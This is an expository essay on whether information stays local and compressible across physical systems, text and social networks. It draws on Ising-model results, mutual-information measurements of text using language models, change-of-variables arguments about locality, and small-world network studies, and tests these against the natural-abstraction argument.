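Gordon and colleagues proved that for a long buffer, the best summary depends on V only through the quantity with the lowest scaling dimension. Their formulas also show that the information a quantity of dimension Δ carries across a buffer of length B falls as e^(−4πΔB/L), where L is the circumference of the cylinder. When B equals L, this information falls by a factor of about 5 for the spin and about 290,000 for the local energy.

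They checked the result on a critical Ising model on a cylinder only three spins around. Below the predicted threshold, the best summary was random. Above it, the summary followed the magnetisation at the edge of V. The interior of V makes no difference because the edge screens it off.

On an open plane, the spin's advantage is smaller. For two regions of width w at a distance r, the information carried by the spins falls roughly as (w/r)^(1/2), and the information carried by the local energies falls roughly as (w/r)⁴. At a distance of ten widths, these factors are about 0.3 and 0.0001. As in the multipole expansion, distance weakens the other quantities but doesn't remove them, so the summary is small only for observers who tolerate some error.

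Observers in different places may also disagree about its value. At the critical point, the average spins of two square blocks ten widths apart have a correlation of only about 0.45. Knowing one block's average leaves most of the uncertainty about the other's, so neither is close to being a natural latent. Well below the critical temperature, the majority direction is a good natural latent, as it is in a cold Curie–Weiss magnet.

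### Is the critical point the hardest case?

In his experiment with random linear-Gaussian networks, Wentworth deliberately chose connection weights at the border between regimes where noise dominates and where a single pattern dominates. He concluded that if a system abstracts well at this critical point, it should abstract well everywhere.

The Ising model gives some support to the idea that little information survives over a distance. Almost none survives far above the model's critical temperature, and one bit survives far below it. The renormalization group gives a reason to expect that only a few dimensions survive at temperatures in between, and the small summaries in Wentworth's networks seem to support this.

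But the experiment supports a much narrower claim than his remark. He reported detailed results for only one setting of the weights, in linear networks with Gaussian noise. The border in those networks separates signals that die out from signals that grow, and nobody has shown that it has the same scaling behaviour as a critical magnet. More importantly, "everywhere" can only mean everywhere along the line between weak and strong weights. A cable that carries a million independent bits without error isn't on that line, and strengthening a single pattern wouldn't produce such a cable. Text also seems to be an exception.

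### Failures of screening off away from equilibrium

In the critical magnet, correlations fade slowly while screening off is perfect. Screening off can also be imperfect in a system whose correlations fade quickly. The Markov length is the distance over which conditional mutual information decays as the separating region gets thicker. *Diverging conditional correlation lengths in the approach to high temperature* (2025) shows that this length can grow without limit when an ordered magnet is suddenly heated into its disordered phase.

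In a toy magnet, the region needed to screen off two others gets thicker as the correlations between spins weaken. All the spins start out pointing up or all pointing down, with equal probability. Heat then flips them independently until each spin's average along the original direction is only m. Two regions A and C are independent given the original direction, so a region B between them screens them off only to the extent that B reveals that direction. B needs several times 1/m² spins to reveal it reliably. When m falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the correlation between two spins falls from 0.01 to 0.0001, while the number of spins B needs rises from hundreds to tens of thousands.

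Small disturbances can also make screening inexact in critical systems. In equilibrium, every microscopic change happens as often as its reverse, which is called detailed balance. *Markov length can diverge in systems whose universal physics is spatially Markovian* (2026) starts from a critical Gibbs distribution, whose conditional mutual information is zero beyond the range of the interactions, and adds a small disturbance that breaks detailed balance. The conditional mutual information then generally acquires a power-law tail, even when the disturbance is irrelevant in the renormalization-group sense. So screening that is exact in a critical magnet at equilibrium may be only approximate in driven systems such as living cells or the weather.

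### How information fades along a text

Lin and Tegmark (2016), in *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics*, measured how the mutual information between two symbols changes with the distance between them in English and French text, about 178 million base pairs of human DNA, and 5,727 notes from a Bach partita. In each case, the information fell roughly as a power of distance. For comparison, they plotted a line of spins through a critical two-dimensional Ising model, where the information scales as the square of the correlation and falls as r^(−1/2).

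The measurements need some care because much of the long-range information in the French sample seemed to come from poems, and much of that in the Wikipedia sample from formatting code. The power laws still matter because many simple models can't produce them.

In a Markov process, each symbol depends only on the one before it. Lin and Tegmark proved that mutual information in such a process then decays exponentially, unless the process splits into separate parts or runs in cycles. For symbols τ places apart, it eventually falls in proportion to

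|λ₂|^(2τ)

where λ₂ is the second-largest eigenvalue of the table of transition probabilities. The party game with one noisy word is an example. Its λ₂ is 0.8, and the formula accounts for the drop from 0.008 bits after ten players to 0.0001 after twenty.

The theorem also covers hidden Markov models, in which the visible symbols are noisy observations of a hidden Markov process. By the data processing inequality, two visible symbols can't share more information with each other than the hidden states behind them. A modeller could get around the theorem in practice by treating the last thousand symbols as the current state of a Markov process, but even for DNA's four letters, this would take more than 10⁶⁰⁰ parameters.

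A grammar can produce correlations that fade slowly. Suppose that a text starts as a single symbol, which produces two new symbols, each of which produces two more, and so on. Two symbols τ places apart in the finished text typically have a common ancestor about log₂ τ generations back, so the path between them through the tree has only about 2 log₂ τ steps. The information they share decays exponentially with the number of steps, and because that number is proportional to the logarithm of the distance, the information decays as a power of the distance.

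For example, suppose each symbol is one of two words and each copy goes wrong with probability 0.1, as in the party game. Words a thousand places apart are then about twenty copying steps apart and share about 0.0001 bits. In the party game, players a thousand places apart would share about 10⁻¹⁹⁴ bits. Lin and Tegmark proved that some context-free grammars, which generate sentences by expanding symbols in this way, produce power laws. Their proof doesn't show that text gets its correlations from such a hierarchy.

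Newer measurements cover longer distances. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that in a large collection of web pages, the information between two characters falls only as d^(−0.12) at large distances d, over at least a hundredfold range of distances. In Wikipedia, it falls more abruptly after about a thousand characters.

They also tested screening off by using language models to estimate how many bits it takes to encode the next character given the preceding N. If a block of fixed length screened off everything before it, this number would stop falling once N reached that length. For web pages it was still falling at about 10,000 characters, though for poetry it seemed to level off. So a short stretch of text doesn't screen off what came earlier, unlike a column of spins in a critical magnet.

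A topic or style that runs through a whole text would also make earlier passages useful, much as a mean field links the spins of a magnet, so characters thousands of places apart needn't act on each other directly. Scheibner and colleagues consider this explanation and point out that, once the shared topic is known, the remaining uncertainty would have to be very small, less than half a bit per character.

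### How much one block of text reveals about the next

The information shared by pairs of symbols doesn't determine how large a summary has to be. In *L2M*, Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) give the example of a text in which every token (the word or piece of a word that a language model processes as a unit) is the same. Any two tokens share the same amount of information, however far apart they are, yet a single token summarises the whole text. They also built two families of Gaussian variables in which the information between the most distant pairs followed the same power-law decay. When they split each sequence into two blocks, the blocks' shared information grew as a power of the sequence's length in one family but only as the logarithm of the length in the other.

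The grammar in the previous example belongs with the slower kind. If its text is cut at any point, at most one hidden symbol per generation has descendants on both sides, and given those symbols, the two sides are independent. A text of a million two-valued symbols has about 20 generations, so the two sides share at most 20 bits. In one-dimensional critical systems in physics, the shared information also grows only logarithmically, according to Chen and colleagues. Correlations between pairs can therefore follow a power law even when the summary is very small.

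For real text, they estimated the shared information with language models, mainly the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. They compared how well the model predicted the second half of a passage with and without the first half. In old books and in Wikipedia, the shared information grew roughly as L^β, where L is the length of the passage. The exponent β depended on the corpus and the estimator but was always well above zero. If β is 0.6, the two halves of a passage ten times as long share about four times as much information.

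This puts a lower limit on the memory of a language model that reads from left to right. Such a model can use earlier text only through what it has stored, so by the data processing inequality, its predictions can't share more information with the past than the store contains. To capture everything the first half reveals about the second, the store must grow at least as fast as L^β.

Transformers, the most common kind of language model, keep a set of numbers for every previous token, so their memory grows in proportion to the text's length L, which is more than enough. Recurrent networks and state space models compress the past into a state of fixed size, so a long enough text will exceed that state's capacity unless the model is made larger.

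Chen and colleagues tested the prediction with GPT-2, a transformer, and Mamba, a state space model. On artificial Gaussian data with power-law growth, GPT-2's error stayed steady along sequences of 4,096 tokens, while small Mamba models got worse toward the end and larger ones did better. On books, versions with about 130 million parameters performed similarly early in the sequence, but GPT-2 did better later on. A model must meet the limit to use distant text, but meeting it doesn't guarantee good predictions. Mamba needs less computation for long texts, so a larger Mamba model can still be the more efficient choice.

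*Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* (Lufkin, Dawes and Krishnamurthy, 2026) extended the measurements to documents of about 131,000 tokens, using 500 historical books, 500 scientific documents and four language models. The information between adjacent windows of equal length grew as a power of that length over a thousandfold range, with exponents between 0.60 and 0.66 for books and between 0.56 and 0.63 for scientific documents.

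They also tested whether text has the same structure at every scale. If it does, making both windows λ times longer should multiply the shared information by λ^β, even when one window is longer than the other. Their data fitted this rule closely for earlier windows of 8,000 to 64,000 bytes. With β = 0.6, the rule implies that doubling the length of the earlier window adds about 20% to the information it shares with the later one. The newer half of the doubled window therefore does not fully screen off the older half from the later window, and the amount of information the older half adds keeps growing as all the windows get longer.

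Computer code and formal proofs don't behave like this. In code, the gain from doubling the context stayed roughly flat up to about a thousand bytes, then declined. In proofs written in the language Lean, the gain peaked at a few hundred bytes. Lufkin and colleagues therefore didn't fit power laws to either.

### Disputes over the growth rate

The idea that text has power-law growth goes back to Wolfgang Hilberg, who in 1990 reanalysed Claude Shannon's experiments on how well people guess the next letter. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) treats it as a plausible candidate for a universal law of language. But estimates of the exponent have varied widely:

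| Method | Estimated exponent |
|---|---|
| Hilberg's analysis of human guesses, up to about 100 letters | 0.5 |
| Compression programs | 0.88 to 0.95 |
| Language models, Chen and colleagues | About 0.57 to 0.76 |
| Language models, Lufkin and colleagues | 0.56 to 0.66 |

*Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) reports the lower of the two compression figures and notes that it varied little between languages. Chen and colleagues argue that compression tends to overestimate exponents, because compressors leave some redundancy in a text and part of it looks like shared information.

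Lufkin and colleagues expect their own method to err in the other direction, by underestimating the exponent. A language model is usually worse at using distant text than nearby text, so it should miss more of the information in long passages, and a better model should give a higher exponent. But in both families of models they used, and for both kinds of document, the larger model gave a slightly lower exponent. They also caution that the improvement in a model's predictions is only a proxy for mutual information and need not bound it.

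A more basic disagreement is whether the growth is a power law at all. Tanaka-Ishii (2026), in *Repeated Sequences Reveal Gaps between Large Language Models and Natural Language*, counted how often stretches of text recur in novels and used the counts to estimate how entropy grows with the length of a stretch. A power law tended to fit shorter books better, but for longer books a power of the logarithm was increasingly the better fit. The difference would be large for long stretches. When the length L rises from a thousand characters to a million, L^0.6 grows 63-fold, while the square of log L grows fourfold.

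Tanaka-Ishii's results don't directly contradict the others. Exact repeats are short, up to about 60 characters in one novel of almost 600,000, so they give little evidence about windows of tens of thousands of characters. The method also gives extra weight to common phrases and measures the entropy of one stretch of text instead of the information shared by two. Lufkin and colleagues' measurements are more direct evidence for long windows, and they favour a power law, though no finite text can show that the growth continues forever.

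Whether the growth is logarithmic or a power law matters more to the abstraction argument than the exact exponent. Two batches of n flips of a coin with unknown bias share about ½ log₂ n bits, plus a constant. Longer batches reveal the same number, the bias, more precisely. Lufkin and colleagues cite an argument by William Bialek and co-workers that logarithmic growth is typical of sources with finitely many parameters, and that no model with finitely many parameters can produce power-law growth. If text follows a power law, longer texts keep adding new things to remember.

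### Slow fading and growing summaries

Slow fading and a growing summary are therefore different failures, and neither implies the other:

| Example | Information between two distant points | What screens off one side from the other | Size of the summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A very cold Ising chain | Hardly fades | Any single spin | About one bit |
| A two-dimensional magnet at its critical point | Fades as r^(−1/2) | Any full column of spins | A few quantities dominate at long distance |
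| A million parallel Ising chains at J/kT = 1 | Fades exponentially | One spin from every chain | Thousands of bits at ten steps, then almost nothing |
| A branching grammar with two symbols | Fades as a power of distance | The hidden ancestors on both sides' family trees | At most the logarithm of the length |
| Long English prose | Fades roughly as a power of distance | No short stretch of characters | Grows roughly as the 0.6 power of the length, if the recent estimates are right |

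A magnet at its critical point poses little problem for the abstraction argument because few quantities still matter far away. Prose is a harder case because a complete summary of the preceding text keeps growing as the text gets longer, so no fixed list of numbers can capture all the relevant information. But these measurements count everything that helps to predict the exact wording, including minor characters' names and an author's favourite phrases. Two readers can forget most of that and still agree on the plot. The summary's growth therefore doesn't show how much of the information readers need to share a concept.

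## Whether locality depends on the choice of variables

Adding the electric field as a variable in a description of charges turns an all-to-all graph into a local one, and eliminating the field turns it back. If the graph depends on the choice of variables, locality might be a property of the description rather than of the world. Observers who used different variables could then find different Markov blankets and keep different summaries.

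*Locality from the Spectrum* (Cotler, Penington and Ranard, 2017) mentions a classical example. Four beads slide along a wire and affect each other only when they touch. One can also treat their positions as the coordinates of two particles in a plane, the first at (x₁, x₂) and the second at (x₃, x₄). When beads 1 and 3 collide, both particles change course, even if they are a kilometre apart because x₂ and x₄ differ by that much. Both descriptions predict the same motion, but the interactions are local only in the first.

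### Spins that are also particles

The Jordan–Wigner transformation is a standard quantum example. Take a row of spins. The operator Zₖ is +1 if spin k points up and −1 if it points down, and Xₖ flips the spin. Let the Hamiltonian, the operator for the total energy, be

H = −J · (X₁X₂ + X₂X₃ + …) − h · (Z₁ + Z₂ + …)

Only neighbours interact. Now call an up spin a particle and a down spin an empty site. Electrons and other fermions have the peculiarity that exchanging two of them reverses the sign of the quantum state, and operators on separate spins don't produce this sign. The transformation supplies it by counting:

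cₖ = (−1)^(number of up spins to the left of k) · bₖ

Here bₖ turns spin k from up to down, and cₖ removes a fermion from site k. So removing the fermion at site 100 acts on a hundred spins, and flipping spin 100 acts on a hundred fermion sites.

The energy stays local all the same. In the product XₖXₖ₊₁, the two strings of signs cancel everywhere to the left of site k, which leaves

XₖXₖ₊₁ = (cₖ† − cₖ)(cₖ₊₁† + cₖ₊₁)

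where cₖ† adds a fermion. Each Zₖ depends only on whether site k has a particle. The same Hamiltonian therefore describes spins that influence their neighbours and fermions that hop between neighbouring sites. Loizeau and Sels (2024), in *Quantum mereology and subsystems from the spectrum*, treat the two as different ways of dividing one system into parts.

A small change can destroy this double locality. If a weak field adds a term proportional to Xₖ at every site, the spins still interact only with their neighbours, but the term for site 100 now involves a hundred fermion sites. Cotler and colleagues also point out that the obvious extension of the transformation to two or three dimensions doesn't keep local Hamiltonians local.

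### A change of variables that removes a natural latent

In the classical Ising chain, one can keep the first spin, s₀, and replace the others with the products that gave the correlations, b₁ = s₀s₁, b₂ = s₁s₂ and so on. These variables do not interact with each other.

The common direction of a very cold chain is a natural latent over the spins, but among the new variables, which describe the same magnet, only s₀ reveals it. No two of the new variables share any information, so only a constant is a natural latent over them.

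A similar method turns any list of continuous variables into independent ones, by replacing each variable with its percentile given the values of all the earlier ones. The claim that some set of variables makes a snapshot of the world local is therefore trivially true unless the variables are restricted, for example by requiring that one fixed set also make the laws of motion local.

### One theory in two spaces

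Two descriptions of the same system can even differ in their number of dimensions. In the best-known holographic duality, which physicists conjecture but haven't proved in general, a theory of gravity inside anti-de Sitter space is equivalent to a theory without gravity on its boundary, which has one dimension fewer. An operator at a point deep inside corresponds to an operator spread over much of the boundary. Interactions are local in the boundary theory and, to a good approximation, in the gravity theory too.

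Locality is limited in different ways in the interior and boundary descriptions. According to Cotler and colleagues, the interior can be divided into places only for some states, and the division breaks down where there is a black hole. The boundary theory has an enormous number of variables at each point, and Cotler and colleagues speculate that it may be too chaotic for an observer to stay in one place.

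### How much the energy levels determine

Cotler and colleagues investigated whether such examples are typical or exceptional. A Hamiltonian written as a large table of numbers in an arbitrary basis doesn't show which parts of the system are the spins. The only information that doesn't depend on the basis is the spectrum, the list of energy levels. They therefore asked which divisions into subsystems, if any, make a Hamiltonian with a given spectrum local.

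For most energy spectra, no choice of variables makes the interactions local. A system of n spins has 2ⁿ energy levels, but a Hamiltonian with only pairwise interactions has 1 + 3n + 9n(n − 1)/2 adjustable numbers. For 20 spins, that is 1,771 numbers to fit 1,048,576 levels. A spectrum chosen at random has zero probability of exactly matching that of such a Hamiltonian.

Their main result concerns Hamiltonians that do have a local description. Having another local description arbitrarily close to the first amounts to certain polynomials in the couplings being zero. A polynomial is zero either everywhere or almost nowhere, so one example without close alternatives proves that almost all Hamiltonians of the same kind have none, and hence only finitely many alternatives in all. A second theorem shows that almost all of them have the same number of alternatives, if one allows complex couplings.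 A single example with no alternative at all would therefore settle the matter for its whole class. (Rotating individual spins, renumbering them or taking the mirror image i → −i doesn't count as an alternative.)

Cotler and colleagues found the examples by computer. For pairwise interactions among 10 spins, one example establishes that the number of alternatives is finite. For rings of 6 spins with the same coupling between every pair of neighbours, they generated 1,000 random Hamiltonians and searched for others with the same spectrum. Every search returned the original or a trivial relabelling of it. This is strong numerical evidence for those rings, but not a proof, and they only conjecture that larger systems behave the same way. The theorems cover finite systems with an ordinary division into parts, which excludes fermions, gauge theories such as electromagnetism, and infinite systems.

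A result that holds for "almost all" Hamiltonians can also have important exceptions. The spin chain in the Jordan–Wigner example has several local descriptions, including one with the roles of J and h exchanged. Symmetric models like this are a vanishing fraction of all possible Hamiltonians but a large fraction of those physicists study. The laws of nature are not chosen at random either, so they could be among the exceptions.

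Approximate locality is much easier to achieve. On three spins, the three-way interaction X₁X₂X₃ and the single-spin term X₁ both have four levels at +1 and four at −1, so a change of variables turns one into the other. In tests with up to 14 spins, Loizeau, Morone and Sels (2023) found in *Unveiling Order from Chaos by approximate 2-localization of random matrices* that pairwise interactions can reproduce random spectra with an error that shrinks exponentially as spins are added. But these interactions can join every pair of spins, so the interaction graph may be as dense as that of a spin glass.

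In *Wave packets from the spectrum*, Cao, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) came closer to ordinary space. They took a random Hamiltonian for 11 two-state systems, in which every system affected every other, and found variables in which a particle travels around a ring of 11 sites as a compact wave packet. Their procedure gives some orderly one-particle motion for any Hamiltonian. But they did not examine how several particles would affect each other, and Markov blankets aren't useful for describing a world with only one particle.

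### The same laws with different facts

Cristi Stoica argues that quantum structure alone isn't enough to identify space. One could describe the world with variables that record where each thing will be an hour from now. Because the laws don't change with time, these variables obey the same laws as the old ones and have the same interaction graph, even though they describe a cup that will fall in half an hour as already broken.

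The Hamiltonian gives no reason to prefer either set of variables, and many other sets are possible. *Does the Hamiltonian determine the tensor product structure and the 3d space?* (Stoica, 2024) shows that, for 10 spins, the transformations that leave the Hamiltonian unchanged have at least 1,024 parameters, while those that leave the division into spins unchanged have only 31. If one treats all the divisions produced by the first group of transformations as the same, entanglement between the parts can never change, because an hour of evolution is then only a relabelling. *Why the Hamilton operator alone is not enough* (2009) had already argued, from an example with two coordinates, that the Hamiltonian doesn't fix the division into systems.

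Stoica argues that also supplying the quantum state doesn't help. The Hamiltonian with today's state is mathematically equivalent to the Hamiltonian with tomorrow's, so any procedure that uses only the Hamiltonian and the state must describe both days identically. In 2025, Soulas, Franzmann and Di Biagio proposed a counterexample that picks out one division by specifying how entangled its parts are. Stoica (2026), in *Comment on "On the emergence of preferred structures in quantum theory"*, replies that the specified amounts must either change in a way fixed in advance, refer to one special moment, or forbid entanglement from changing.

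This is compatible with the results of *Locality from the Spectrum*, which *3D-Space and the preferred basis cannot uniquely emerge from the quantum structure* (2021) explicitly doesn't contest. Cotler and colleagues count two divisions as equivalent when the Hamiltonian takes the same form in both. Their result is about the form of the laws, including the interaction graph, and Stoica's is about which facts hold on that graph. The abstraction argument needs both the graph, which supplies the Markov blankets, and the facts, because observers form concepts about particular things such as cups. A connection between some of the variables and things that observers can measure fixes the facts.

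### Recovering distance from entanglement

In *Space from Hilbert Space*, Cao, Carroll and Michalakis (2016) try to derive space from a quantum state. They start with a system already divided into parts and calculate the mutual information between every pair. The more information two parts share, the shorter the distance they assign between them. They then look for the smallest number of dimensions in which points can have roughly those distances between them.

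The Ising chain shows why this can work. At J/kT = 1, the mutual information between two spins falls by a factor of about 1.7 with each step along the chain, so its negative logarithm grows in proportion to their separation. Someone given the spins in shuffled order could use that logarithm as a distance and reconstruct the chain.

The method requires a state in which the entropy of any large region is half the sum of the mutual information between each part inside it and each part outside it. A collection of singlets satisfies this exactly. A GHZ state of 100 spins fails badly, because a region of 10 spins has one bit of entropy and the formula gives 450.

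In an online discussion of local physics, one reader objected that this explanation looked circular, because three-dimensional space emerges from the graph only if the graph is already of the right kind, and nothing explains why it should be. The objection is fair about the origin of space. Singlets can join the parts in any pattern and still satisfy the entropy condition, so the three dimensions have to come from the particular state. The method is still a test, because it doesn't take the number of dimensions as input and many states would fail it.

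### Learning which things are near

Another reader in the same discussion suggested that the usual statement of locality is backwards. A child's brain may learn which points on the retina are neighbours from which signals usually change together, and which places are close from how things move between them. People would then call strongly coupled things "near", much as one can reorder the shuffled spins. It might then seem true by definition that things interact mainly with what is near them.

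Most patterns of coupling have no useful map, meaning a layout in which variables that share more information sit closer together. In the Curie–Weiss magnet, every pair of spins shares the same amount of information, so all the distances must be equal. Three points can be equally far apart on a sheet of paper and four in ordinary space, but a million need 999,999 dimensions. Such a map has no intermediate layers and doesn't help an observer decide which spins to ignore.

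Having few connections isn't enough either. In a cubic lattice, where each site has six neighbours, 11,521 sites lie within 20 steps of any given site. In a very large random network where each node has only three neighbours, about three million nodes lie within 20 steps of a typical node. No three-dimensional map with reasonable spacing could place all of them close to that node and still keep unconnected nodes apart.

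Even if people learn the meaning of "near" from coupling, it is a substantive fact that a three-dimensional map fits the couplings, and a further fact that the same map fits so many kinds of influence. For example, a child who learns from sight where the table is can also predict when they will bump into it and where the sound of a knock on it will come from.

The argument is weaker if the learner can invent any variables, since the wave-packet result suggests that some approximate order can be found in almost anything. Children don't have that freedom, because their eyes and skin respond to particular physical quantities in particular places.

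### What different observers must have in common

Concepts could be independent of the observer if a single choice of variables is clearly the simplest. The uniqueness results give this some support, at least for exact locality in small systems. Cotler and colleagues also tentatively argue that any lasting observer must belong to a division of the world with local interactions, because if interactions were non-local, an observer confined to a few parts would soon spread over all of them. A dual system may have more than one such local division.

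The other way is for the summaries to survive a change of variables. Reversibly relabelling the variables within each of two regions doesn't change the mutual information between the regions. Suppose one observer records the velocities of the molecules in two boxes and another records their momenta, or even a scrambled but reversible code for them. Any natural latent between the boxes for the first observer is also one for the second. So observers can use different variables as long as they use the same regions.

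The b's in the Ising chain violate this condition. The b's in the right half of a long chain determine which neighbours agree, but not which way any spin points, so the right half no longer contains the information it shared with the left. Observers on opposite sides of a holographic duality would differ even more, because the places they divide the world into would lie in different spaces. They could agree on the total energy, which is the same in every description, but the natural latent theorems don't guarantee that they would share the concept of a cup.

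## Locality among the large-scale things that agents model

People model cups, shops, neighbours and governments rather than field values. Any other agent with limited memory also has to replace many detailed variables with fewer large-scale ones, a process physicists call coarse-graining. The locality premise could be true of fields and still fail for these large-scale variables. To predict one large-scale thing from another, agents need screening off among these variables too.

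### A shop that is closed for one of two reasons

Suppose a shop is open, closed for lunch or closed for repairs in any given hour. If it is open, it stays open for the next hour with probability 0.8, and otherwise closes for lunch or for repairs with equal probability. A lunch break ends with probability 0.5 each hour, and repairs end with probability 0.1. The sequence of states is a Markov chain, because the future is independent of the past given the current state.

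Someone across the street sees only whether the shop is open, which merges the two closed states into one. In the first closed hour both reasons are equally likely, so the chance of reopening in the next hour is the average of 0.5 and 0.1, or 0.3. Each further closed hour multiplies the odds in favour of repairs by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. After n closed hours in a row, the chance of reopening is

0.1 + 0.4 / (1 + 1.8^(n−1))

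This is 0.24 after two hours, 0.13 after five and 0.102 after ten. It keeps falling towards 0.1 without reaching it, so no fixed number of remembered hours is enough for an exact prediction. The relevant past goes back to the last time the shop was open, however long ago that was.

The merged chain would stay Markov if lunch breaks and repairs were equally likely to end, but such cases are exceptional. According to *Lumpings of Markov chains, entropy rate preservation, and higher-order lumpability* (2012), Gurvits and Ledoux showed that the chains that stay Markov after merging are nowhere dense, meaning that any range of transition probabilities, however narrow, contains a smaller range with no such chain. *Higher-Order Kullback-Leibler Aggregation of Markov Chains* (2016) likewise describes merged chains with a memory of any fixed length as rare.

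The same chain could run along a row of places instead of a series of hours. Each place would then interact only with its neighbours, but the merged value at one place wouldn't screen off the places to its left from those to its right.

In this example the damage is small, since remembering more than ten closed hours can improve the forecast by only about 0.002. An observer can also undo the merging by treating the reason for closing as a hidden variable, which restores the original chain.

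### A local magnet that loses its locality

Coarse-graining can damage locality more seriously in a magnet, because the influence of distant variables may not fade at all. Van Enter, Fernández and Sokal (1992), in *Regularity Properties and Pathologies of Position-Space Renormalization-Group Transformations*, completed an argument by Robert Israel about the two-dimensional Ising model. They keep only the quarter of the spins whose row and column numbers are both even, and study how these spins depend on one another. In the full model, a spin's four neighbours screen it off from everything else.

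Suppose the kept spins in a large box alternate between up and down like the squares of a chessboard. Some hidden spins lie directly between two kept spins, one up and one down, whose influences cancel. The other hidden spins have only hidden neighbours. So the kept spins exert no net push on the hidden ones, which behave like a magnet with regularly spaced holes.

If this magnet with holes is cold enough, most of its spins point the same way, and a slight bias at the edge determines which way. A ring of kept spins around the box supplies that bias. If the ring points up, so do most of the hidden spins, all the way to the centre. The kept spin at the centre, if allowed to vary, tends to align with its four neighbours, which are all hidden spins. The ring therefore influences the central spin even though all the kept spins between them are fixed, and this influence persists however large the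 box is.

How cold the magnet must be follows from a short calculation. Write K for J/kT, and take a hidden spin that lies between two other hidden spins, s and s′. Summing over its two directions gives 2cosh(2K) if s and s′ agree and 2 if they disagree. This has the same effect as a direct coupling K′ between s and s′, where

K′ = ½ ln cosh(2K)

After this step, the remaining hidden spins form an ordinary square grid with coupling K′, which orders when K′ is above the critical value of 0.44. This requires K to be above 0.764, or a temperature below about 58% of the original magnet's critical temperature. At K = 2, the central spin points up with probability above 99.9% if the ring points up, and below 0.1% if it points down.

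The kept spins therefore don't follow a Gibbs distribution for any reasonable energy function. Van Enter, Fernández and Sokal count an energy function as reasonable even if its terms join any number of spins at any distance, as long as the strengths of all the terms involving a given spin have a finite sum. *On the prevalence of non-Gibbsian states in mathematical physics* (van Enter, 2012) describes the resulting dependence as action at a distance.

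Gentler methods than throwing spins away can fail too. Van Enter and colleagues prove the same kind of result at low temperature when the majority in each 7-by-7 block determines a new spin, and when blocks of any even width are replaced by their averages. For averages, the failure occurs in a magnetic field of any strength, so the original magnet needn't be at a phase transition. *Decimation of the Dyson-Ising Ferromagnet* (2016) shows that the failure can also occur in a one-dimensional chain if its couplings weaken slowly enough with distance.

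At high temperatures, keeping only some of the spins leaves a proper Gibbs distribution. Arz (2026), in *Pathology-Free Real-Space Renormalization Group Theory on an Inverse Limit Space*, notes that the proven cases where this fails are mostly at low temperatures and rarely extend to the critical temperature. These cases therefore don't refute the renormalization group's account of critical points, but they make its foundations harder to establish.

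Arz proposes working with finite grids, on which these failures can't occur. There, the negative logarithm of any positive probability distribution can serve as an energy function, but that function need not be local. In a finite magnet the ring still controls the central spin, so the energy must include terms that connect them across the box, which is still a failure of locality for the abstraction argument.

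### Dobrushin's reply

The chessboard pattern is extremely unlikely. At K = 2, the probability that a single spin points against its four neighbours is about 10⁻⁷. A chessboard ten kept spins wide contains about fifty such spins, so its probability is roughly 10⁻³⁵⁰.

A Gibbs distribution must satisfy its locality condition for every configuration. In a 1995 talk in Renkum, the Netherlands, the Russian mathematician Roland Dobrushin announced a repair programme that would allow rare exceptions by requiring the condition only for a set of configurations whose total probability is one. This led to two weaker definitions. In an almost Gibbs distribution, the influence of distant spins fades for all configurations outside a set of probability zero. In a weakly Gibbs distribution, the terms of the energy need only have a finite sum for almost every configuration.

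The repair works for the magnet that keeps a quarter of its spins. Le Ny (2013), in *Parsimonious Description of Generalized Gibbs Measures*, explains that the magnet's distribution is almost Gibbs, and constructs an energy function whose terms decay exponentially beyond a length that depends on the configuration. So a typical kept spin has an approximate Markov blanket, but the blanket must be thicker in some places than in others.

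Other systems are harder to repair. In the random-field Ising model, every site has its own randomly chosen magnetic field, which stays fixed while the spins vary. According to *Introduction to (generalized) Gibbs measures* (2007), the offending configurations can have a total probability of one when the fields and spins are described together. The joint distribution is still weakly Gibbs, but van Enter warns that it violates the principle that equilibrium minimises free energy. *Relative entropy and variational properties of generalized Gibbsian measures* (2004) suggests for similar reasons that the weakly Gibbs class is too broad for a sensible thermodynamics.

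Rapid heating can also create the problem. If a magnet starts out cold and is then subjected to random flips at a high temperature, its distribution remains Gibbs for a short time and then ceases to be. *A large-deviation view on dynamical Gibbs-non-Gibbs transitions* (2010) reports that the distribution later becomes Gibbs again only if there is a magnetic field. Even without a field, however, it approaches an ordinary high-temperature distribution exponentially fast. A distribution can therefore fail the exact definition and still be very close to a local one, and closeness matters more for agents who tolerate small errors.

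### Telephones, markets and the internet

Agents also build connections that make distant things neighbours in some models. A phone call from London to Sydney passes through each cable and relay in between, so the physics is local. But a model whose nodes are people leaves out the cables and relays, so an edge connects the two speakers directly.

Duncan Watts and Steven Strogatz showed in *Collective dynamics of 'small-world' networks* (1998) that a few such edges can greatly reduce the average distance between nodes. They started with a ring of 1,000 nodes, each joined to its ten nearest neighbours. Two nodes were on average about 50 steps apart, and clustering, the share of pairs with a common neighbour that are themselves joined, was about two-thirds. Moving one end of a randomly chosen 1% of the edges to random nodes cut the average distance by more than two-thirds but reduced clustering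 by only about 3%.

They found the same combination in real networks. Among 225,226 film actors, joined if they had appeared in a film together, the average distance was 3.65 steps, compared with 2.99 in a random network of the same size and density. But the clustering coefficient was 0.79, almost 3,000 times as high as in the random network.

Social distances are short on a global scale too. Jeffrey Travers and Stanley Milgram published an experiment in 1969 in which 296 people tried to get a document to a Boston stockbroker by passing it through acquaintances. Only 64 of the documents arrived, after an average of about six steps. Lars Backstrom and colleagues measured the distances between 721 million Facebook users in 2011 and found an average of 4.74 steps. In February 2016, when Facebook had 1.59 billion users, the company put the average at 4.57. A Facebook link can be a very weak tie,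 so these distances don't measure how much influence travels between people.

Wentworth considered this problem when he tested random networks. He replied that physical space makes it hard for large numbers of variables to interact over such short causal distances, because other variables with local interactions usually mediate between them. He also noted that social and biochemical networks have clusters and modules, which make their connections much more localised than those in random graphs.

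The data support the second point. Watts and Strogatz found clustering, and a 2011 study by Johan Ugander and colleagues reported that 84% of Facebook friendships were between people in the same country. But a clustered network can still have short distances, as the rewired ring shows. On Facebook, only three or four layers of people separate a person from a typical stranger, far fewer than the layers of air between a toaster and a thermometer.

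The mediating variables don't solve the problem either. A signal in the cable between London and Sydney passes through an enormous number of physical layers, but it loses almost no detail because engineers design the relays to correct errors.

People are the more likely source of information loss. They never pass on most of what happens to them, and friends who retell a story change or shorten it. But a video that people forward unchanged can reach a billion viewers in full detail.

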